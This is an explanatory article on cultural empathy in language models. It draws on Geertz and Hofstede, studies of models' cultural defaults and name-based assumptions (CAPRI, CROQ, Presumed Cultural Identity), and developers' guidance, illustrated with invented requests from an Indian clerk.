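# Cultural empathy in language models: keeping norms, symbols and conventions instead of a generic style

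## What cultural empathy means for a language model

A language model shows cultural empathy when it recognises which cultural conventions apply to a request and responds within them. The term describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that it feels anything. Models that do not recognise these conventions tend to fall back on a polished, generic style that is not tied to any place and stays much the same whoever is asking.

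Take an invented case. Anita Verma, a clerk in a government office in Lucknow, asks a model for a leave application to her superior, Rakesh Sharma. She wants to attend her cousin's haldi and marriage on 12 and 13 March. (At a haldi, relatives smear turmeric paste on the bride or groom before the wedding.) In the generic register, the model might produce this:

> Hi Rakesh, I hope you're well! I'd like to take 12 and 13 March off for a family event. I'll make sure everything is covered while I'm away. Thanks so much, Anita

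Within the conventions of Indian office English, it might produce this:

> Respected Sir, With due respect, I wish to inform you that the haldi and marriage of my cousin are on 12 and 13 March. I request you to kindly grant me leave for these two days and do the needful. Thanking you, Yours faithfully, Anita Verma

Both letters ask for the same two days. In the first, Anita, a clerk, calls her superior by his first name and almost announces her absence instead of asking permission. The letter also drops the haldi, which Mr Sharma would have recognised at once. He would understand the letter but might find it offhand, and that would reflect badly on Anita. In a Bengaluru software company where everyone uses first names, though, the second letter could look stiff or even sarcastic, so knowing that the writer is in India is not enough to choose between them.

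### Culture, norms and symbols

Scholars have never agreed on what culture is. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz counted eleven definitions in a single chapter of one introductory textbook. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) give a definition that is useful for work on language models. They define culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and keep changing by interacting with one another. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, add that members of a culture contest its patterns and that most people take part in several overlapping traditions.

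The letter helps define several narrower terms. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, such as that a junior asks a superior's permission before taking leave. A convention is a customary form of expression, such as opening with "Respected Sir". Cultures can share a norm but follow different conventions. A clerk in Germany may also have to ask permission politely, but would use different formulas. A symbol is a word, object, dish, image or figure that carries a particular meaning for members of a culture, as turmeric does at a haldi. A register is a variety of language that suits a kind of situation, and Anita would use a different one in a text message to her cousin. A cultural marker is a word, phrase or construction that signals membership of a language community, as "do the needful" does for speakers of Indian English.

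Researchers have studied these things very unevenly. Liu and colleagues' table of datasets and similar resources lists nineteen papers under norms and morals but only five under styles, registers and genres, the category that covers most of the difference between Anita's two letters.

A working scheme for sorting cultural material comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared the values of IBM employees in 40 countries. Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, pictures culture as an onion with four layers:

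- Symbols form the outer skin. They are words, gestures, pictures and objects whose meaning only insiders recognise.
- Heroes are people, real or imaginary, whom a culture prizes and treats as models for behaviour.
- Rituals are collective activities that a group does not strictly need to reach its ends but considers socially essential. Hofstede's own examples include ways of greeting and paying respect, so "Respected Sir" belongs here. Mr Sharma could grant the leave without it.
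- Values are the core: strong feelings about what is good or evil, decent or indecent. People learn them early in childhood, and many remain unconscious.

An outsider can observe the first three layers, though not necessarily what they mean to insiders, but has to infer values from how people act. Someone judging a model's output can use the onion as a checklist to catch a common problem, where the output gets the outer layer right but the values wrong. For example, a letter might mention turmeric but still address a superior as a buddy.

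The scheme is much less informative about any one person. Hofstede first tried to analyse the IBM answers by individual, but found they made far more sense when he compared country averages. He also warns against confusing dimensions for comparing societies with dimensions for comparing individuals. A country's average deference to authority is weak evidence of how deferential Anita wants to sound.

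*The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) offers the main alternative. It treats culture as "webs of significance" that people have spun for themselves, and the study of culture as a search for meaning. In an example Geertz borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, one boy's eyelid twitches, a second boy winks at a friend, and a third parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement three times, and telling them apart takes familiarity with a shared code and with the situation. Readers need similar knowledge to interpret "Respected Sir", which is ordinary courtesy from a clerk to her superior but a joke between two old friends.

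Geertz was arguing against colleagues such as Ward Goodenough, who held that a culture consists of whatever one must know or believe to behave acceptably among its members. On that view, an anthropologist could in principle write the culture out as a set of rules. Geertz replied that knowing how to wink is not winking. If Goodenough is right, a long enough list of norms would give a language model most of what it needs, but on Geertz's view the list will fail wherever one form can carry several meanings. Goodenough's view probably fits leave applications better, because they are formulaic, while Geertz's fits irony and fiction better.

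The two schemes also define "symbol" differently. In *Religion As a Cultural System*, an essay in the same book, Geertz applies the word to any object, act, event, quality or relation that serves as a vehicle for a conception, including the number 6. That is too broad for a checklist, so Hofstede's narrower definition is more practical for listing what a text contains. Geertz's account is better for judging whether the text uses those items properly.

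### From a human trait to a model's conduct

Psychologists used the term "cultural empathy" for people before anyone used it for software. In *The Multicultural Personality Questionnaire*, Van Der Zee and Van Oudenhoven (2000) were interested in the traits behind executives' success in international work. The full questionnaire has 91 items on five traits: cultural empathy, emotional stability, flexibility, open-mindedness and social initiative. According to *Validation of the Multicultural Personality Questionnaire Short Form (MPQ-SF)*, cultural empathy here means empathising with the feelings, thoughts and behaviour of people from a different culture.

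The items fit a language model less closely than the name suggests. *The effectiveness of Collaborative Online International Learning (COIL) on intercultural competence development*, a study that used a 40-item version with students, quotes "sympathizes with others" as an item for cultural empathy. Having a feeling for what is appropriate in a specific culture is the item closest to what a user would want from a model, but it counts towards open-mindedness.

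*The Scale of Ethnocultural Empathy* (Wang, Davidson and colleagues, 2003) introduced a second instrument, designed to measure empathy toward people of other racial and ethnic backgrounds. Fifteen of its 31 items concern empathic feeling and expression, according to *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*. The others cover perspective-taking, acceptance of cultural differences and empathic awareness. In one item, reproduced in *The Effects of an Indigenous Health Curriculum for Medical Students*, respondents report whether they share the anger of people who face injustice because of their background. A model's output could not establish that the model shares this anger. Purdue University's *Ethnocultural Empathy*, an adaptation of the same scale, includes an item that a reader can apply to a text, about whether respondents show appreciation of other people's cultural norms when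 they interact with them.

Psychologists often divide empathy into a cognitive part, which is understanding what another person thinks or feels, and an affective part, whose definition varies. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, define affective empathy as emotionally sharing another's feelings. They gave standardised psychological tests to small and large language models and found that the models had significantly lower affective empathy than human participants, despite the models' cognitive strengths. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines affective empathy as the capacity to produce a response that fits the other person's perceived state. A model could meet this second definition without feeling anything.

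Only the parts of cultural empathy that show in conduct carry over to a model, not shared anger or vicarious feeling. A model can infer how a situation looks to the people in it, treat their norms as legitimate, and phrase its reply accordingly. It can also ask when the situation is unclear. According to the encyclopaedia article *Ethnocultural empathy*, the counselling researchers Ridley and Lingle count "probing for insight" among the processes of cultural empathy.

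Both scales rely on people rating themselves, and this method doesn't transfer to language models either. A model can fill in such a form, but Liu and colleagues caution that its answers to direct questions do not always match its behaviour in conversation, so evaluators have to look at what it writes there.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

A model draws on several abilities to write Anita a good letter, and success at one is poor evidence for the others. Verbs such as "know" and "recognise" are shorthand here. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar verbs and states that it does not equate model output with human reasoning.

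One ability is knowing facts about a culture. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which in China is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north. Quiz questions test this knowledge well, but a model can pass them without ever using the facts unprompted.

In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a model that first identifies the social context of a task and then determines whether to consider culture. For example, local norms matter when judging whether a post is hate speech, but not in mathematical reasoning. They found that researchers had put less effort into models that detect the context automatically than into datasets for contexts fixed in advance.

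Writing within a culture's conventions takes more than the right vocabulary. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and honorifics, from latent signals, such as tone, formality and indirectness. For example, a letter can open with "Respected Sir" and still be too blunt.

Cultural empathy includes leaving a writer's own conventions alone. Suppose Anita drafts the letter herself and asks only for a spelling check. A model that replaced "do the needful" with "take the necessary action" would fail her, even if it could have written "do the needful" unaided. It would also fail her if it added "Respected Sir" to a draft she had deliberately kept plain.

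The best evidence that these abilities come apart concerns something humbler than letters. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built a dataset called CAPRI, in which a user chats with a model and then asks about a photograph. The user might mention buying a thermometer at the French retailer Fnac and then ask what temperature the picture shows. A suitable answer is in degrees Celsius. In a separate test, the researchers simply asked the model which country the user came from. They write the ideal behaviour as

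$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

where *X* is the conversation, *B* a possible cultural background and *y* the answer. (The answer also depends on the photograph, which this formula leaves out.) In words, the model should weigh the answer that suits each background by how likely that background is, given the conversation.

Given cues, the models handled the last term of the formula, identifying the user's country, much better than the whole, choosing a suitable unit. The researchers report results for the best model from each of four families (Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Llama) on 3,672 conversations about units of measurement. With no cues, the models almost never named the user's country but guessed a suitable unit 30 to 60% of the time. A single cue raised the accuracy of country identification to around 80%, and further cues made it almost perfect. Accuracy in choosing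 units rose much more slowly and remained lower. When the researchers told the reasoning models to infer the user's background before answering, unit choice caught up with country identification, although a sizeable gap remained for smaller Qwen and Gemma models.

The models therefore had the facts and could make the inference about the user, but they did not combine the two without being prompted. Units are an easy case because each country in this part of the test has a standard answer. The result cannot show how wide the gap would be for a leave letter, which has no standard answer.

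### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, and each can push it towards the generic register. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting each next fragment. The contents of that text heavily influence what the model can later draw on. Plum and colleagues point out that the text is far more likely to mention Christmas than Diwali, or New York than Nairobi.

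Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and learning from preferences, in which people or other models compare replies and training makes the favoured kind more likely. If the example writers and the judges both prefer brisk, friendly prose, that style can become the default for everyone. A model may then answer Anita with "Hi Rakesh" even though it learned from thousands of Indian office letters in pretraining.

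### Homogenisation and erasure

Cultural homogenisation means that texts from different cultures become more alike, or that texts from one culture become less varied. Writers on AI use the term for at least four different things, and each requires its own comparison.

One model may repeat itself, which a tester can see by sampling many replies to similar requests. Different models may also resemble each other. In CAPRI's conversations without any cues, most replies declined to guess the user's country, but when Llama, Qwen and Gemini models did name one, it was most often the United States. Cultures may converge, which only a comparison of people's writing with and without AI help can reveal. Hershcovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. An edit may also strip the cultural markers from a single text, which a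 tester can see by comparing the draft with the revision. A model could do this to Anita's letter even if its answers to other requests were varied.

Studies of homogenisation often rely on embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and one can treat it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

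$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. If the average score across many pairs of texts rises once people write with AI, the texts have grown more alike in whatever the embedding captures. Most embeddings mainly capture meaning, so Anita's two letters might get a high score despite the difference in deference. Shen and colleagues trained their representations specifically to place texts from the same culture close together, which off-the-shelf embeddings are not trained to do.

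A model's output can also leave a culture out or reduce it to a caricature. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, call the first omission and the second simplification, and they measured both. To measure omission, they asked travel applications built on a language model which city to visit, given an interest such as art or spirituality. Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including Central, Western and Eastern Africa, never appeared in the 280 replies. Some heavily recommended regions had little variety in the cities named. The replies named ten different cities in Southern Europe, but London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe and Paris for 94% of Western Europe's.

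To measure simplification, the researchers had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture (art, architecture, museums) were in the West, and nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. African cities were also more likely than those of any other continent to be described in terms of their economy. The travel replies had a similar slant, with Southern Asia well represented only when the user asked about spirituality. Adding one famous city per region would fix omission but not simplification, because the model would still recommend Varanasi only to travellers interested in spirituality.

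## Deciding whose conventions a reply should follow

In Anita Verma's leave application, the writer and the reader share an office and its conventions. Many requests are less simple. Anita might write to a supplier in Germany, or ask a question without mentioning where she is. To decide whose conventions to follow, a model can work through four questions in order and stop when the answer is clear:

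1. What did the user ask for? If Anita wants her letter to sound American, the model should make it sound American.
2. Whose text is it? If Anita wrote the draft, her conventions stay unless she asks for a change.
3. Who will read it? A new letter has to make sense to its recipient and strike them as polite. If Anita is only asking for information, she is the reader.
4. What do the language, any named place, the user's name and any supplied text suggest about culture? These clues can fill a gap, but they should not override an answer the model already has.

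Even an explicit instruction can be ambiguous. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and then a user writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and forgotten about French speakers, or it may have wanted English regardless of the user's language. If nothing else in the instructions helps, Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. Without any such instruction, Claude answers in the user's language by default.

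The clues in the fourth question vary a lot in strength. Supplied text is usually the best, because it shows conventions in use. If Mr Sharma signs his emails "Rakesh", the model learns more from that than from any general fact about Indian offices. A named place narrows the choice, but "India" doesn't distinguish a government office in Lucknow from a software company in Bengaluru. Language is weaker, since people speak French in Dakar and Montreal as well as Paris. Earlier studies cited in Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) found that models tend to associate French mainly with France. A name is the weakest clue, because people keep their names when they migrate and often pass them on to children who grow up elsewhere.

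### Acting on an uncertain clue

A model with a guess about the relevant culture can follow it silently, ask the user, state the assumption or offer alternatives. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If *p* is the probability that the guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

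$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure that Mr Sharma expects "Respected Sir", and that Anita would need a minute to fix a wrong greeting. If the model guesses, she loses six seconds on average, less than she would spend answering a question. If she might send the letter unread and embarrass herself, the loss from a wrong guess, *L*, is much larger and the question is worth asking. Stating the assumption reduces *L* because she can spot the mistake before sending the letter. Offering alternatives also reduces *L*, but gives her more to read.

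OpenAI's examples follow this pattern. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team they mean, because three well-known teams share the name. It may skip that question if it has a stored memory that the user supports the San Francisco Giants. That memory is directly relevant to the user's request, which a person's name rarely is.

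Often the model can word its reply to avoid making an assumption. When a user asks what to ask a nurse before a procedure, OpenAI wants the reply to say "your nurse" rather than "her", which would assume the nurse's gender. Careful wording requires no extra effort from the user, so it is worth trying before the other options.

### What happens when models trust a name

Implicit personalisation occurs when a model changes its answer because of unstated assumptions about the user. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how far a first name can trigger it. They used a dataset of Facebook users' names to select 30 popular names from each of 30 countries, and put each one in the model's instructions as "My name is…". The models answered open questions in English about food, clothing, rituals and traditions, both with and without a name.

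The main experiment covered four open-weight models, all small by current standards: Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 32B, Mistral Nemo and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. Each produced around 90,000 replies. A larger Llama model judged whether each reply leaned towards a particular culture, and its verdicts were 95% accurate on a sample of 300 that two PhD students had labelled. To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers calculated

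$$\text{Bias}_{\text{adj}} = \text{Bias}_{\text{name}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{no name}}$$

where each term on the right is the share of replies that leaned towards the culture in question.

Korean and Russian names had some of the largest effects, raising the share of Korean and Russian suggestions from Llama by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. The average effect was much smaller. For clothing, the mean share rose from 7.1% without a name to 12.1% with one, and for traditions it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. Most individual names produced few biased replies, while a minority produced many. Questions containing the word "tradition" were especially likely to produce biased replies. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models gave fewer suggestions from the matching country than with no name.

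A name is a poor basis for guessing a user's culture because several countries may share it. Replies to "Maria" leaned towards Mexico 11.5% of the time, the United States 9.1% and Italy 9.0%, but towards Portugal only 0.8%. Replies to "Mark" leaned towards the United States ten times as often as towards Canada. A Portuguese Maria or a Canadian Mark would therefore be more likely to get another country's customs than their own.

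Pawar and colleagues did not ask users whether they minded such replies, and someone with a Korean name may be glad of a Korean recipe. They also treated each country as a single culture and used one-off questions instead of conversations. When they scored the replies with a second method, based on a database of cultural facts, the two methods agreed well about the most affected countries but only moderately overall (a rank correlation of 0.42). A smaller trial with GPT-4o-mini gave similar results to the main experiment.

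Still, the pattern is hard to defend as good personalisation. The models here acted on a single poor clue, although models in the CAPRI experiments often failed to act on several good ones. Pawar and colleagues conclude that models should tell users their assumptions so that users can correct them.

### Four requests from one person

Suppose Anita makes four requests. Her background is the same each time, but the best way to handle it is not.

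In the first, she pastes in an email to Mr Sharma and asks the model to polish it. Her draft reads: "Respected Sir, Kindly find attached the attendance register for March. Two entries is missing and I will revert with the same by Monday." (In Indian English, to revert is to reply.) A good response would be:

> Respected Sir, Kindly find attached the attendance register for March. Two entries are missing, and I will revert with the same by Monday.
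>
> I corrected one verb, added a comma and left your wording alone. I can also write a version in international business English if you need one.

The draft shows which conventions Anita uses, so the model should follow them. Asking which variety of English she prefers would delay her for little benefit, and a second version she didn't ask for might suggest that something was wrong with hers. *Claude's Constitution* makes a similar point about a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want its content changed. The last sentence of the reply covers the possibility that Anita may have meant something more drastic by "polish".

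Next, she asks for an email to Ms Vogel, a supplier in Hamburg, about a late delivery of printers. There is no draft this time, and the reader is abroad:

> Dear Ms Vogel, Our order of 40 printers was due on 2 March and has not arrived. Could you please tell me the new delivery date? Thank you for your help. Kind regards, Anita Verma
>
> I've kept this fairly formal. If you and Ms Vogel use first names, you could change the greeting.

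The model leaves out "revert with the same" because Ms Vogel might not understand it. It should adapt whatever affects understanding and otherwise keep to ordinary courtesy. It does not need to write in a supposedly German manner, because Germans' reputation for bluntness is very weak evidence of how Ms Vogel likes to be addressed, and a blunt email would go out under Anita's name. For a routine enquiry, one version with a stated assumption is enough. If Anita wanted to threaten to cancel the order, the tone would matter more, and the model should ask about the relationship or offer a firm version and a gentle one.

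In her third request, Anita asks, "What should I wear to a wedding?" The model's memory contains her name but not where she lives.

> I'd check the invitation for a dress code first. Smart, fairly formal clothes suit most weddings. It's usually safest to avoid the bride's colour, which is white at many church weddings and often red at Hindu ones. Where is the wedding, and what kind of ceremony will it be?

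A model that went by the name would recommend a sari. A useful check, which Anthropic applies mainly to requests that might be harmful, is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Some of the Anitas would be going to Hindu weddings, others to a church in Leicester, and some would be Spanish or Swedish, since Anita is an ordinary name in both countries. Stating the assumption ("Since you're probably Hindu") would let the user correct it, but it would also be rude. An assumption about the event or the place is much easier to state politely than one about the person.

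Some questions have no useful general answer because the answer varies by country. An Egyptian user in Cohere's survey asked in English what an average wedding costs and got estimates that had nothing to do with Egypt. A model that does not know which country the user means should ask, or give a figure and say which country it is for.

Finally, Anita writes: "My parents want me to turn down a job in Pune because I would be living alone. What should I do?" The model could go wrong in two opposite ways. It could tell her to set boundaries because it is her life, which treats her parents' view as an obstacle. Or it could assume that she must obey them because she is Indian. She has described the norm herself but has not said how much weight she gives it, so the model should ask, and offer some help in the meantime:

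> Do you want the job? If so, it could help to find out what worries your parents most. If it's safety, you could look for a women's hostel or share a flat with a colleague, and invite them to see it. If they object to your leaving home at all, a relative they trust might help you talk it through. You could also take the job without their agreement, or turn it down because their agreement matters more to you.

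In a comparable example from OpenAI, a user asks whether to leave a partner, and the approved reply begins by saying that only the user can decide. That respects the user's freedom, but it also takes a position, because some families make such decisions together. The reply to Anita leaves her free to decide by herself or to follow her family's wishes. If her parents' objection were religious, the model should work from what she says her family practises, not from a general account of Hinduism.

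### The argument over a plain default

If all four questions leave open whose conventions to follow, one fallback is a plain style with full sentences, a neutral greeting, unambiguous dates and no idioms. This differs from the generic register, which may include first names and exclamation marks.

There are several reasons to use a plain style by default. A notice to staff in six countries cannot follow the etiquette of each. Many people also want standard English, for example in an application to a foreign university, and would be dismayed to get a reply in what the model took to be their dialect. Privacy is another reason, since someone who gives a name to sign an email has not invited the model to infer their ethnicity or religion. A wrong guess can also offend. OpenAI gives an example in which two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same mathematical proof and should get the same score.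 It would be odd for a model to ignore Maria's name when marking her proof but use it to guess what she would like for dinner.

The main objection is that every default is somebody's convention. An email that gets straight to the point is plain to one reader and curt to another. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood raises the related concern that specific groups of people write the principles developers give their models, so the models may reflect those groups' perspectives.

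In Cohere's survey, 63% of the 81 respondents said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. A German respondent complained of errors in formality, and a Korean respondent said that replies felt too generic or Western-centric. Among those whose main language was not English, 89.5% said they switched to another language when they used AI, usually English, mainly because they thought the answers were better.

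The survey is better evidence of the kinds of complaint people have than of how common they are. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in the problem. It recruited volunteers through social media and research contacts, and did not ask which models they had used. Half of them worked in technology or engineering. Cohere reported that 67% moderately or strongly agreed that AI would marginalise their culture further or reduce it to stereotypes, but that figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale.

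Defenders of a plain default can reply that users can change it with one sentence, but may never notice a silent guess about who they are. Critics can answer that only people whose conventions differ from the default have to write that sentence, and they have to write it every time. Both points are fair, and the second is a good reason for products to let people save a preference they have stated themselves.

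When Pawar and colleagues gave no name, replies about food, clothing and traditions drew most often on Japanese and Indian culture, which complicates the common assumption that the default is Western. This may be partly because a judge notices a kimono more readily than a suit and tie, which can seem to belong to no culture.

A plain default seems reasonable when readers are unknown or mixed, but it is a bad choice for a draft that already has its own style or a question that only has local answers.

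### Developers' rules on pluralism, tone and locale

Askell and Carlsmith want people from many ethical traditions to be able to recognise Claude's conduct as sensible, open-minded and "culturally savvy", and they do not tie Claude to a single ethical theory. They concede that this aim is not fully neutral between ethical positions. Where neutrality is impossible, they look for value judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with. They note that what is appropriate on political and religious topics may vary across regions and cultures. Because Claude talks to so many people at once, they want it to be wary of pushing its own views and of making everyone's views more alike. Claude may adapt its tone to the context, for example by being more playful in casual conversation, while its character and values stay the same.

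In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), local relevance includes local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values. The company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum and teaching methods. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

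That limit would stop a government from ordering a flattering national history and calling it localisation, but it does not settle whose balance of facts is right. Several of Cohere's respondents, writing in languages such as Egyptian Arabic, Korean and Croatian, complained that models gave them Western accounts of historical events. A model could address this by covering more perspectives for every user, in every language, which would improve the balance without varying it by country.

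The *Model Spec* passages discussed here are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The main changes listed there concern teenagers, false premises, guidance for older models, and openness about a model's capabilities and limits, and none concerns culture or locale.

### Norms that harm people or conflict with facts

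A norm can be genuine and widely shared and still do harm. Carnegie Council's *How do we celebrate differences without falling into the trap* (2009) describes pluralism as respecting the diversity of human experience without making the mistake of relativism, accepting whatever people have a rationale for, or of absolutism, insisting on only one true way and condemning other cultures. The Council asks whether relativists must accept polygamy, indentured labour and ethnic cleansing. These cases are not equally difficult, since some countries permit polygamy and their citizens disagree about it, while almost nobody openly defends ethnic cleansing.

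A model can explain a norm, write within it or endorse it, and these call for different degrees of caution. It can explain how families negotiate a dowry, the money or goods that a bride's family gives to the groom's, without approving of the practice. It can also write a short story in which a father haggles over a motorcycle for his son, and the story will be better if the haggling is accurate. But if a real groom's father asks for a letter demanding a dowry, the model should refuse, because the letter would pressure the bride's family and Indian law forbids such demands. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people.

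OpenAI wants a model, by default, to answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But the model should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects as judgemental an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

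This works well for a general question about an institution. A harder case is how some jirgas have settled feuds, by giving a girl in marriage to the other family. If a user asks about this practice, the reply should explain how it works and say plainly that it violates the girl's rights. Describing it respectfully as one cultural perspective among several would ignore her.

Beliefs that conflict with the evidence need similar care. Suppose a matchmaker has told Anita that she is *manglik*, meaning that the position of Mars in her birth chart will supposedly bring trouble to her marriage. If she asks what the word means, the model can explain it. If she asks whether her husband will really be in danger, the model should tell her that there is no evidence for it. Askell and Carlsmith similarly say that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because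 the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask whether it does. They advise more caution where a belief could cause harm, as with alternative medicine.

Politeness can also conflict with the truth. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to avoid even white lies, yet in many places it is considerate to praise a disappointing present. The conflict mostly disappears when the model is writing for someone else. Askell and Carlsmith apply their honesty rules only to what Claude sincerely asserts in its own voice. If Anita wants to thank an aunt warmly for a sari she will never wear, the model can help her write the compliment because Anita is the one paying it.

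## Measuring what a model assumes when no culture is named

If Anita asks what people eat at a wedding and doesn't mention a place, the model's answer has to come from somewhere. One reply reveals little about where, because the next reply might be different. A tester needs many questions and a count. The basic method has five steps:

1. Write open questions about subjects such as food, manners or festivals, whose answers vary from country to country.
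2. Remove every clue to a place, including currencies, dishes and people's names.
3. Collect the model's answers in each language of interest.
4. Record which country each answer draws on. A second model usually does this, and people check a sample of its work.
5. Work out each country's share and compare the shares with some standard.

The last step needs the most thought, because the tester can only call a result high or low relative to a baseline. If 10% of the answers are about Japan, the tester could compare that with an equal share for every country, a share proportional to population, the answers people would give, or the same model's answers at an earlier stage of training.

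### The CROQ study

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, applied this method to eight models. Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subtopics. Typical examples are "What is the role of neighbors?" and "What traditional dances exist?" The researchers drafted the questions with GPT-5.1, manually removed accidental references to places, and translated the set into 24 languages, including English, Chinese, Hausa and Basque. Each model therefore answered 31,680 questions.

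Many of these questions could sensibly be answered with "it depends on the country." To prevent that, the researchers added the placeholder "in region/place" to each question, followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five places that each answer mentioned or implied. The researchers checked 264 answers by hand, all in English, Spanish, Catalan or Basque, and found that GPT-4o-mini was right on 98% of them.

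The language of the question had the largest effect. Between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o-mini) of references were to countries where that language is official. Command R's figure was the lowest partly because 15% of its answers gave no identifiable place.

Japan had the most remaining references across all models and languages (13,261), followed by the United States (9,518) and India (3,940). Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write at one point that six of the eight models preferred Japan, but by their own counts only five did: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. GPT-4o-mini and Command R mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned Japan and the United States 1,493 times each.

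Even in English, the eight models mentioned Japan most often, 2,893 times compared with 2,028 for the United States. They mentioned India only 695 times in 10,560 English answers, compared with 7,423 times in the same number of Hindi answers. If Anita asked her questions in English, as many educated Indians would, she would lose most of the Indian answers she would have got in Hindi.

The ranking of countries also changed with the subject. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment. Answers in languages with more text on the web covered a wider range of countries. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the number of countries named was 0.84.

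### Normalised entropy

A list of country counts is hard to compare across models, so the researchers also calculated normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the references are spread. If a model names *n* countries and country *i* receives a share $p_i$ of the references, then

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}$$

The score is 1 when every named country has the same share of references and approaches 0 when one country has nearly all of them. Suppose a model names four countries, each in 25% of its references. The top and bottom of the fraction are both ln 4, or about 1.39, so the score is 1.0. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the top falls to 0.94 while the bottom stays at 1.39, and the score is about 0.68.

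Suppose another model names ten countries, with 82% of its references going to Japan and 2% to each of the other nine. It names more than twice as many countries, but its score is only 0.38. A developer who reported only the number of countries would think this model the most varied of the three. A few rare mentions raise that number but do little for anyone who gets a typical answer.

Entropy doesn't show which country a model favors. A model that wrote about Norway 70% of the time would score the same as one that wrote about the United States 70% of the time. Entropy also doesn't measure how countries are portrayed, so a model could score high by spreading its references over 150 countries while reducing each one to a caricature. A low score can be appropriate. Hindi questions scored 0.14, against 0.69 for English ones, mostly because the answers were about India, which is probably what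 most people asking in Hindi want.

### Before and after post-training

To find out when the favourites appear, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models that had only been through pretraining, known as base models, with the finished versions. They used only the English questions. For the OLMo family, they could also test the versions from after supervised fine-tuning but before the later stages. The table shows some of their results, and each cell gives the number of countries named, then the normalised entropy.

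| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109; 0.78 | not tested | 174; 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95; 0.70 | not tested | 136; 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80; 0.77 | not tested | 154; 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144; 0.66 | not tested | 127; 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 102; 0.84 | 151; 0.63 | 158; 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 88; 0.77 | 151; 0.65 | 161; 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 114; 0.74 | 145; 0.66 | 124; 0.64 |

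Entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. It rose very slightly in Gemma-2-9B, although the researchers describe the fall as consistent across all models. In the OLMo models, most of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning. The later stages usually changed little, although OLMo-2-32B regained half of the entropy it had lost.

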